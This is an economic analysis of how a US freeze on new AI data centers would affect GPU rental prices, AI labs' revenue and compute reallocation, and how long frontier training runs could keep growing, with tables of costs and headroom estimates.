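At $3 an hour, the rent in the example is:

500,000 H100e × 100 days × 24 hours × $3 = $3.6 billion

Renting an H100 costs about $3 an hour in late 2026, but quotes vary widely. Most renting happens under private contracts of at least six months, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). SemiAnalysis estimates one-year contract prices by surveying more than 100 buyers and sellers. Advertised prices tend to be higher. In mid-October the median advertised price was $3.53 an hour, 29 percent above the $2.74 paid in actual transactions, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

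Rental prices also change quickly. The H100's price on the trading platform Ornn rose 22 percent in the month to early September (정, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, 2026). The cloud company Nebius raised its list prices for Nvidia chips by 17 to 21 percent from October 1 (TMTPost, *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*). The table also includes Amazon's price for prepaid blocks of time, from IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), and late-November prices from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

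| Date | Type of price | Price per H100e-hour | Cost of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | H100, one-year contract | $1.70 | $2.0 billion |
| March 2026 | H100, one-year contract | $2.35 | $2.8 billion |
| Early September 2026 | H100, Ornn | $3.28 | $3.9 billion |
| Mid-October 2026 | H100, transactions | $2.74 | $3.3 billion |
| October 2026 | H100, Nebius list price | $4.50 | $5.4 billion |
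| October 2026 | H100, Amazon prepaid block | $5.97 | $7.2 billion |
| November 28, 2026 | H100, implied price | $2.95 | $3.5 billion |
| November 28, 2026 | B200, implied price ($9.52 per GPU) | $3.81 | $4.6 billion |

The last two rows best indicate what a large buyer would have paid at the end of November, but a chip's price depends only partly on its peak speed. The H200 is as fast as the H100 but has more memory, which helps with inference, and it rented for $6.88, more than twice the H100's price. The H200's price had jumped nearly 15 percent in a week, so the market for it may also be thin.

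Nobody could rent 500,000 H100e at once at these prices. In early 2026, half of the providers that SemiAnalysis asked had no H100s or H200s left, even for an order of 64 GPUs. The closest precedent for a rental of this size is Anthropic's June lease from SpaceX, which provided about 550,000 H100e for $1.25 billion a month, or $3.10 per H100e-hour.

Long contracts are much cheaper than short ones. According to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), CoreWeave charged about $40 million per megawatt per year on contracts of three to six months, while five-year contracts at other companies cost $9.7 million to $18.7 million. A megawatt of GB200s provides about 1,200 H100e, counting only the power of the computing equipment, so these prices equal $3.80 per H100e-hour on short contracts and $0.90 to $1.80 on five-year ones.

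A lab with five-year contracts might therefore pay only $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion for the chip time in the example. But moving the chips would cost it the current price, because that is what it would have to pay to replace them.

### Revenue from the chips that serve customers

EconoTimes reported that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, or $1.82 of revenue per dollar of compute. Less than a third of that compute served customers, so each dollar spent on serving them brought in at least $5.50, or $6.70 if the share was 27 percent.

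Multiplying the $3.6 billion rent by these ratios gives $20 billion to $24 billion in lost sales, which is far too high because the ratios are based on what Anthropic paid for its chips, and it paid much less than $3 an hour. If its capacity was on course to quadruple during 2026, Anthropic averaged about 1.7 million H100e in the first half and paid around $1.20 per H100e-hour. On those figures, each H100e serving customers earned $6.50 to $8 an hour, and lost sales in the example would be $8 billion to $10 billion.

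On these figures, only 460,000 to 570,000 of Anthropic's H100e were serving customers, so the example would have used nearly all of them. The loss is therefore close to Anthropic's entire revenue for 100 days, which was $9 billion.

The equivalent figure for OpenAI in 2025 is about $5 billion. OpenAI earned roughly $2 per dollar of serving compute, if serving customers cost half of its revenue, and it paid about $2 per H100e-hour. The comparison makes Anthropic look somewhat better than it should. When Anthropic sells through Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it counts everything the customer pays as revenue and records the cloud company's cut as a marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. A lab that stopped making such a sale wouldn't owe the cut, so it would lose less than the full revenue.

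These averages also overstate the loss because a lab would cut its least valuable service first. It could start with free users, then limit flat-fee subscribers who use far more than most, and cut businesses that pay per token last. No lab publishes its revenue by chip, but as a rough estimate, Gan's square-root rule for the value of customer service implies that the least valuable chip earns half the average.

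The next table applies that rule to Anthropic's third quarter. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports revenue of $16.956 billion, equivalent to $18.4 billion over 100 days. The table assumes that Anthropic had an average of 2.8 million H100e and used a third of them, about 950,000, to serve customers.

| H100e taken for 100 days | Share of serving chips | Sales lost at average revenue | Sales lost if the least valuable use goes first |
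|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 11% | $1.9 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 250,000 | 26% | $4.9 billion | $2.6 billion |
| 500,000 | 53% | $9.7 billion | $5.7 billion |

Reallocating the first 100,000 H100e would cost Anthropic about $4.15 per H100e-hour in lost sales, and the last 100,000 about $5.60. The first figure is only a little above the rental price. Economic theory suggests the two should be close, because a lab that can earn $4 from a chip it rents for $3 should keep renting more until the gap closes. Anthropic couldn't close the gap completely because chips were scarce, and it also chose to put research ahead of some sales.

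If half of the 500,000 came from experiments, lost sales would fall to $2.6 billion. Research would also slow, which wouldn't appear in the accounts.

### Customers who don't come back

Losing customers to rivals is the hardest cost to estimate and could be the largest. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year. If rationing drove away customers who account for 3 percent of that revenue for two years, the company would lose about $4 billion, more than the rent in the example.

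Customers have cheap alternatives in open-weight models. Ornn Data's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026) compared eleven of them with eight closed models. At a given level of capability, the cheapest open model completed a task for about a fifth of what a closed one cost. Some open models are good enough for much of the work that a lab would stop serving first.

Better models also keep customers, so a lab can lose business by training too little. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Mowshowitz attributes this partly to users' dislike of several new Claude models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. If so, customers respond to model quality within months, and a successful training run could win back more business than the lab lost by rationing.

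Under a national freeze, a lab's American rivals would be short of chips too, so customers it turned away might find no spare capacity elsewhere in the country. The risk of losing customers would be greatest for a lab that rationed alone. However, data centers abroad could keep growing, and companies there could serve open models to American customers.

### What a freeze would do to prices

A freeze would probably make chips more expensive, since demand has been growing faster than supply even with rapid construction. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve them grew 3.4-fold.

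Epoch AI estimated capacity by modeling how Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, would run on the world's 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40 percent of all AI compute at the end of 2025. How fast a chip reads a request depends mostly on how fast it calculates, while how fast it writes the answer depends mostly on how fast it moves data out of memory. A chip can read one user's request while writing another's answer, so the total time depends on whichever takes longer. Epoch AI then adjusted its results to fit 111 benchmark runs of a similar model.

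It found that these chips could generate between 20 billion tokens per second, for requests with 8,000 tokens of input, and 500 million, for requests with 128,000, which are common in long coding sessions. The chips' combined speed grows 3.4-fold a year and their memory bandwidth 4.1-fold, and in the long run the slower-growing of the two determines the growth rate of token output.

The demand estimate is cruder. The number of tokens Google processes grew about tenfold in a year, as did an outside estimate for all providers. To check the level of demand, Epoch AI assumed that every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Apple or Meta. That would take 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second.

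This range overlaps the range for capacity, so the levels don't show that chips are scarce. The case for a shortage depends on the growth rates, and the tenfold figure probably overstates how fast demand for chips is growing. A token in a search summary from a small model counts the same as a token of code from a large one. Prices for a given quality also fell over the period, which encouraged use. Epoch AI calls the estimates highly uncertain.

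Rental prices suggest a smaller gap between demand and capacity. If demand outgrew capacity by a factor of 2.9 (10 ÷ 3.4), and each 1 percent rise in price cut use by about 1 percent, prices should have nearly tripled in a year. The H100's rental price rose only about 74 percent between October 2025 and late November 2026, although the starting and ending prices come from different indexes. More efficient software and smaller models presumably explain much of the difference.

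There were also signs of a glut by late November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply" in the preceding weeks. Parekh reports that Anthropic was handing back chips and that SpaceX had cut its price for a Blackwell GPU from $15.50 an hour to about $11, which is still $4.40 an hour per H100e. Parekh adds that new limits on Chinese companies' access to chips could free more chips for American labs.

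It's too early to tell whether this is a pause or a turning point. B200 rental prices were still higher in November than in May, by 28 percent for short-term rentals, 22 percent for one-year contracts and 14 percent for two-year contracts, according to TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. That prices rose less for longer contracts suggests renters expected the shortage to ease as companies built more data centers. A freeze would remove that expectation, so prices for long contracts might rise the most.

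Growth in total spending on chips gives a rough upper limit on how much the rental price could rise in the first year. If prices rose 74 percent while capacity grew 2.6-fold, spending rose about 4.5-fold. That is plausible for the fastest-growing buyers, since Anthropic's quarterly compute bill rose fivefold over a similar period. If spending grew 4.5-fold again while a freeze held capacity constant, the rental price would also rise 4.5-fold, to about $13. The real increase would probably be much smaller, because customers could use data centers abroad and investors would have less reason to fund rapid growth.

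| Price after a year of freeze | Per H100e-hour | Cost of the example |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $2.95 | $3.5 billion |
| Price doubles | $5.90 | $7.1 billion |
| Spending keeps growing 4.5-fold | $13 | $16 billion |

Higher prices would affect even a lab that owned its chips or rented them on a multi-year lease. Its bills would stay the same, but customers would pay more for each token, so every chip it moved to training would cost it more in lost sales. If the freeze allowed operators to replace old chips, capacity would keep growing and prices would rise less.

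### Whether efficient serving frees chips

Labs can also make each chip serve more customers. Whether that frees any chips depends on how much more people use AI when it gets cheaper. If a lab passes all of its savings on to customers:

chips needed afterwards ÷ chips needed before = efficiency gain<sup>elasticity − 1</sup>

The elasticity is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 percent. If efficiency doubles, the lab needs 29 percent fewer chips at an elasticity of 0.5 and 41 percent more at 1.5. Gan cites a figure just above 1, at which the lab needs about as many chips as before.

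SemiAnalysis considers demand relatively inelastic for now, because AI tools can be worth five to ten times what they cost. If that is right, a price cut wouldn't increase use much, and efficiency gains would free many chips. SemiAnalysis helps arrange rentals and sells data on them, so it has some financial interest in a strong market. Demand is probably more elastic over several years than over a few months, since it takes time to build products around cheaper AI.

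If a lab kept its prices the same, doubling efficiency would free half of its serving chips, minus those needed for normal growth in use. Keeping prices the same would be easier during a freeze, because rivals would have little spare capacity to undercut the lab.

Providers may already be using the easiest ways to get more output from each chip. In one common technique, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Epoch AI estimates that this makes a chip 1.6 to 2 times as productive, but most providers probably do it already. Serving more users at once also raises output, up to a limit. A rack of 72 GB200s reaches its maximum output with about 870 simultaneous users if their requests are short, but with only 130 if each request has 25,000 tokens of input.

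Labs can save more compute by moving users to smaller models. In 2026, Kimi K2.6 scored about as well on Epoch AI's capability index as GPT-5 had in August 2025, and its output tokens cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-5.5's. Part of the price difference is profit margin, but much of it is probably due to Kimi's smaller size. Epoch AI expects that in a shortage, ordinary users would shift to small models while coders and businesses paid more for the largest ones. Ordinary users might hardly notice, since small models match the best models of a few months earlier.

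### Whether the labs could afford it

Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public, according to Mowshowitz. The $3.6 billion in the example is less than 3 percent of that and about a fifth of the company's third-quarter revenue. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute in that quarter.

Its profits are a tighter constraint than its cash. Rijo reported that this short-term compute helped turn an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million in the third. Another $3.6 billion in rent would have increased the loss to more than $4 billion, just as the company was preparing to sell shares. Much of the cash is also needed for other things, including about $71 billion in commitments due within a year.

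OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, according to Your AI Reference (2026), though how much of that remains is unclear. The example run would add 7 percent to the $50 billion OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026. Neither company would find the cost trivial, but both could clearly afford one such run.

Using 500,000 H100e for training all year would cost $13 billion at $3 per H100e-hour. At $13, it would cost $57 billion, or more than 40 percent of Anthropic's cash. At the higher price, a lab would have a strong reason to shift chips it already controlled from experiments and free users to training before renting more.

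### Who gains from scarcity

Owners of chips already running would gain as soon as their contracts let them raise prices. SemiAnalysis says rising rents most benefit cloud companies with short contracts, many H100s or new capacity about to open. A freeze would cancel much of that new capacity, but it would help companies with short contracts or many H100s, including SpaceX, whose contracts have 90-day exit clauses.

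When a contract has years left, the tenant gets the gain. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Microsoft, for example, pays the cloud company IREN about $9.7 million per megawatt a year for capacity. At CoreWeave's short-term price, the same capacity would cost about $30 million more. IREN can't collect that difference until the contract ends, and the rent it receives now is close to the cost of building such a site, spread over five years.

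Frontier labs would be only partly protected from rising prices. Anthropic, for example, would be protected by its long contracts but would pay more for short-term rentals. Startups and universities without contracts would do worst, since they would have to bid against the labs for any compute that became available.

Old chips would also keep their value for longer. The short seller Michael Burry argued in 2025 that large technology companies exaggerate their profits by assuming AI chips stay useful for too many years. If a freeze forbade replacement, that assumption would look much more reasonable, because owners could not install anything better. If it allowed replacement, much of the gain in value would instead go to whoever controlled buildings with power and cooling, and Nvidia could keep selling new chips for those buildings.

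## How long could reallocation keep frontier training growing?

If the United States stopped building AI data centers, labs could probably keep enlarging their biggest training runs at the usual pace for about a year by taking chips from other uses. The plausible range is four months to two years if operators can't replace old chips, and slightly longer if they can. AI progress could slow sooner, because the chips would come partly from experiments and paying customers.

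### The headroom formula

Suppose the largest run uses a share *s* of the country's running chips when the freeze starts, and the most it could take is *m*. The size of the largest run grows by a factor of *g* each year, and installed capacity by a factor of *h*. After *t* years, the run's share is *s* × (*g*/*h*)<sup>*t*</sup>. Setting that equal to *m* gives the time until the run reaches its limit:

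years = ln(*m*/*s*) ÷ ln(*g*/*h*)

For example, suppose a run uses 2 percent of the stock and could take up to 20 percent, runs grow 4.5-fold a year, and capacity stays constant (*h* = 1). Runs reach the limit after ln 10 ÷ ln 4.5, or about 1.5 years. Raising the limit to 40 percent adds less than six months, because runs double in size in that time.

The formula applies only when *g* is greater than *h*, because otherwise the run's share never rises. It also assumes runs keep the same length and utilization, so a run with 4.5 times the computation needs 4.5 times the chips.

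### How fast training runs grow

The standard estimate of *g* is 5, with a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6. It comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* and covers frontier language models since 2020.

The data behind this estimate are weak for recent models. The largest run in the data is still Grok 4, from July 2025, and in May 2026 Epoch AI said it had limited data on closed models released after early 2025. Some older estimates are also indirect, such as the training compute of Claude 3 Opus, which Epoch AI inferred from the model's benchmark scores.

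Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, forecasts slower growth. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, he estimates that the largest pretraining run of 2026 took 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and he expects 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> in 2028 and 2.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> in 2031. That is growth of 3.9-fold a year until 2028 and 2.2-fold a year afterwards.

A comment, apparently also by Nesov, on *My picture of the present in AI* shows where a figure like 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> comes from. It assumes that a lab with 1 to 2 gigawatts used 300 megawatts, enough for about 200,000 H100s, for three months at 8-bit precision and 40 percent utilization. A lab could certainly have done this, but no lab has disclosed using 300 megawatts.

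OpenAI's models also suggest a lower growth rate. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and GPT-6 Astra, released three and a half years later, probably took 0.8 to 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup>, which implies growth of 2.9 to 3.4 times a year. Growth could speed up again, since labs have added chips faster than they have enlarged their training runs.

The cases below use a main value of 4.5, the midpoint of Epoch AI's four- to fivefold range from May, and an alternative value of 3.

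### Cases for both kinds of freeze

The estimates in earlier sections put *s* between 1 and 6 percent, with a central value of 2 percent. Using only its own chips, OpenAI could give one run 5 to 10 percent of the national stock. That share could reach about 20 percent within three years if OpenAI also won half of the chips that outside users might give up, at the top of the estimated range.

*h* is 1 if operators can't replace chips. Otherwise, it depends on how quickly they refit their halls. By Nesov's figures, a rack of Nvidia's new Rubin chips does about 2.2 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per watt as a GB200 rack. Operators who refitted a quarter of their power capacity each year with chips 2.2 times as efficient as the old ones would raise total computing capacity by 30 percent a year. The table uses that rate for a freeze that allows replacement, and shows how many years it would take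 the largest run to reach its limit.

| Share now | Most it could take | Headroom | No replacement, runs grow 4.5× | No replacement, runs grow 3× | Replacement, runs grow 4.5× | Replacement, runs grow 3× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 10% | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2% | 5% | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 2% | 10% | 5 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 2% | 20% | 10 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
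| 1% | 20% | 20 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 3.6 |

The middle row is the central case. When runs grow 4.5-fold a year, allowing chip replacement adds only about three months, because chips improve much more slowly than runs grow. Even if operators refitted half of their capacity each year, which would be expensive, reallocation could sustain that growth for only 1.6 years.

The starting share could change before a freeze begins. A GPT-6-sized run would use about 1 percent of the stock expected at the end of 2026. If OpenAI's next run uses 400,000 Blackwell chips, as Nvidia's chief executive has suggested, the starting share would be about 4 percent. Frontier training could then grow for seven months before reaching a limit of 10 percent.

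The 20 percent rows are somewhat optimistic because most cloud contracts won't expire in the first year. Suppose a lab can use 10 percent of the stock immediately, and that limit rises steadily to 20 percent over three years. A run that starts at 2 percent would reach the limit after 1.3 years instead of 1.5.

A lab that had to train at a single site would have less time. The size of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, but a freeze would end that growth. The largest now, Colossus 2, has about 5.5 percent of the expected stock. A run that started at 2 percent of that stock would outgrow OpenAI's site in Abilene in five months and Colossus 2 in eight.

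In practice, labs increase the size of their training runs in jumps. A lab with a headroom of five could train one model with five times the compute of its last, or two models in succession, each with a little over twice the compute of the one before.

### Longer runs, wear and unfinished buildings

Labs can also get more computation from the same chips by training for longer. The length of frontier runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, which estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. On current trends, labs will reach that length around 2027.

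The limit exists because a lab that starts later can use better chips and methods. If these improve at a continuous rate *r*, the value of a run of length *L* that must finish by a given date is proportional to *L* × e<sup>−*rL*</sup>, which is largest when *L* = 1/*r*. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold. This makes *r* equal to ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4 per year, and the best length 8.6 months.

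Under a freeze that forbids replacement, a lab gains nothing by waiting for better chips, so the best length for a training run rises to 11 months. Stretching a 100-day run to 11 months multiplies its compute by 3.3. If runs grow 4.5-fold a year, that adds more than nine months to the times in the table. But the model comes out much later, and the lab can't use those chips for anything else in the meantime. If methods improve tenfold a year, the best length is five months, and stretching the run that far adds less than four months to the times in the table.

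Chip wear hardly matters over such short periods. If 5 percent of chips failed permanently each year and nobody replaced them, the 1.5 years in the first example would shrink by less than three weeks.

All the cases assume that developers stop work on unfinished data centers, as the U.S. Senate bill would require. An exemption for projects already under way would weaken a freeze considerably. Gigawatt-scale sites take about two years to build, so many of those due to open in the next two years are already under construction. Epoch AI expects one of them, Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, to have 3.7 million H100e by January 2028, equal to 14 percent of the total US stock of AI compute expected at the end of 2026.

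Labs would gain five to six months of growth if the exempted projects doubled the national stock, and 11 months if they quadrupled it. The labs would also gain sites large enough for much bigger runs.

### Running out of headroom without a freeze

Training runs are growing faster than the stock of chips, even with construction at full speed. If capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and runs grow 4.5-fold, a run that starts at 2 percent of the stock reaches 10 percent in 2.9 years. In the central case, runs would reach the limit nearly two years sooner under a freeze that forbids replacement.

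Epoch AI makes a similar argument about the labs' total compute. It supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their capacity every year, while the world's capacity triples. Their share then doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five.

More recent figures imply that this will happen sooner. If world capacity grows only 2.6-fold a year, and the two labs have about a third of it by the end of 2026 and keep quadrupling their own capacity each year, they will have 80 percent of the world's capacity around the start of 2029.

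From then on, the labs could grow only about as fast as the whole industry. To keep quadrupling, they would need the industry to more than double its capital spending each year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. It doesn't expect progress to stop, because chips would still improve and companies could still train new models on the compute they had.

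How long reallocation could keep frontier training growing therefore depends on when a freeze begins. In 2027, other users would still have many chips that labs could buy or rent. By 2029, a leading lab might have more of its own chips to move to frontier training, but there would be far fewer outside the labs to buy or rent.

Even without a freeze, longer construction times could slow growth. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. That would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. Labs could still enlarge their training runs fivefold a year for another one to two years by giving training a larger share of their compute. That is similar to the table's central estimates, although it applies to a gradual slowdown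 rather than a ban.

### What slower compute growth does to progress

A lab's models could improve more slowly even while its largest run kept growing. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker study this in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure progress by how long humans take to do the software tasks that AI agents complete with 50 percent reliability. This time doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

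In their model, task length depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of a lab's algorithms, which depends in turn on experiments. With rough values that the paper estimates or cites, the long-run relationship is:

growth in task length = 0.454 × (growth in training compute + 0.95 × growth in experiment compute)

Each growth rate here is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. If both kinds of compute grow 4.5-fold a year, task length doubles every six months, which is close to the measured rate.

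Suppose that during a freeze, a lab keeps enlarging its training run 4.5-fold a year with chips that had been serving customers, while its experiment compute stays constant. Task length would then double about every 12 months, half the usual rate of progress. The slowdown wouldn't be immediate, because algorithmic progress takes some months to adjust to slower growth in experiments. Once the training run also stopped growing, algorithms would still improve, but more and more slowly.

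The paper itself applies the model to a much milder slowdown, based on OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In that scenario, AI completes month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and with 80 percent reliability seven years later than the simple trend implies.

The evidence for the model is limited. It was tested on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but share the same algorithms. Task length rose with compute at a similar rate in both, but with some sign of diminishing returns. Allowing for diminishing returns lengthens the delays, from two years to seven for week-long tasks. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth then slows progress by about 45 percent instead of 50.

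*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) makes a more optimistic assumption about progress at fixed compute. Like Gan's model, it assumes the pace of progress depends on how much research compute a lab has, not on how fast that compute is growing. A lab with a fixed stock of chips would therefore keep progressing at its current pace, or faster as its AI became more capable, but without the extra speed new chips would have brought.

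The model covers a future period in which AI already automates machine learning engineering and total compute doubles every six months. If a lab always gives the same share of its compute to research, a freeze without replacement puts it about three months behind schedule after one year, nine months after two, and nearly a year and a half after three. If the lab could install all the missing chips as soon as the freeze ended, the delay would stop growing. If its compute instead resumed normal growth from the frozen level, the delay from a one-year freeze would eventually approach a full year.

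These two models differ most on long freezes. If compute stops growing, progress fades in the first model but continues indefinitely in the second. The first explicitly excludes rapid progress driven by AI systems doing research, so it would be a poor guide if AI took over most of a lab's research during the freeze.

### Better algorithms at fixed compute

Better algorithms and data let a lab train a more capable model with the same chips. Researchers describe this with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the computation, a lab that adopts it has twice the effective compute.

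Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. If the compute used in training runs also grows 4.5-fold a year, effective compute grows 45-fold. Once runs stop growing, effective compute grows only tenfold a year. On a logarithmic scale, which tracks capability more closely, that is 60 percent of the usual rate, or 32 to 72 percent across the interval.

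Some of these gains come from better data. Developers filter out poor text, generate synthetic examples of the tasks they care about, and train small models to imitate larger ones. DistilBERT, an early example of the last method, kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with about 3 percent of the training compute. A freeze wouldn't prevent any of this, though generating data takes chips.

Other gains depend on the size of the run. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design in small experiments, and 26 times as efficient in experiments with 30 times more compute. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* concludes that innovations like this, which help more at larger scale, account for most of the past decade's gains in pre-training efficiency. If so, some of the gain credited to better software came from larger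 runs, and that part would stop when runs stopped growing. But the experiments were far smaller than frontier runs and didn't cover better data or post-training.

Recent history suggests that progress can still be fast at a fixed run size. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. For much of that time, the training compute of the best models grew slowly. But the labs' total compute grew several-fold a year, so they could run many more experiments, which they couldn't do under a strict freeze.

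### Two readings of a freeze

Some critics expect a freeze to have little effect on frontier AI for some time. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* argues that existing data centers would keep running and companies would spend their money on better research with the compute they had. A year-long freeze might delay frontier AI by only a few months.

The estimates mostly support this argument for a one-year freeze. If the largest run uses 2 percent of the stock and runs grow 4.5-fold a year, the largest run would need 9 percent after a year, which is near the top of what OpenAI could provide from its own chips. A delay of a few months also fits the result from *Agreements Have a Clock*. The argument is weaker if the largest run already uses 6 percent, and it fails for a two-year freeze unless runs grow more slowly. Starting from 2 percent, the largest run would need 40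 percent of the stock after two years, which is probably more than any one lab will have. If runs grew threefold a year, it would need 18 percent.

The opposing view is that a freeze would slow progress almost immediately by reducing experiments, revenue and investment. The argument about experiments is the strongest. To give one run 9 percent of the national stock, OpenAI would have to use roughly 40 to 50 percent of its American compute, so it would have to cut other work long before the run reached its limit. Even a lab that didn't cut its experiments would lose the growth in experiment compute it normally relies on. In the model by Whitfill and coauthors, losing that growth is enough to eventually halve the rate of progress.

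The effect on revenue is less clear. A lab that moved chips to training would have fewer for its customers, but scarcity would let it charge more for the rest. Allowing old chips to be replaced would help revenue more than the table shows, because new chips have improved faster at serving AI agents than in computing speed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to serve agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing speed grew 2.6-fold.

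Investment is the weakest part of the case in the short run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies may sharply reduce their spending if AI fails to earn enough revenue, which would leave progress more dependent on better algorithms. But that warning is about weak demand, and under a freeze demand could stay strong while supply was fixed. The largest labs also already have enough cash for at least one much larger run. Investors would be more likely to pull back if a freeze looked permanent, since a lab that couldn't add chips would have less use for new money.

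A rule on how labs use their chips could restrict training much sooner than a construction freeze. The AI Futures Project has suggested, as an example, that labs spend at least 70 percent of their compute on outside customers and 25 percent on safety work whose code and results they publish. That would leave 5 percent for everything else. For a lab with a fifth of the country's AI compute, that is 1 percent of the national total, less than OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-6.
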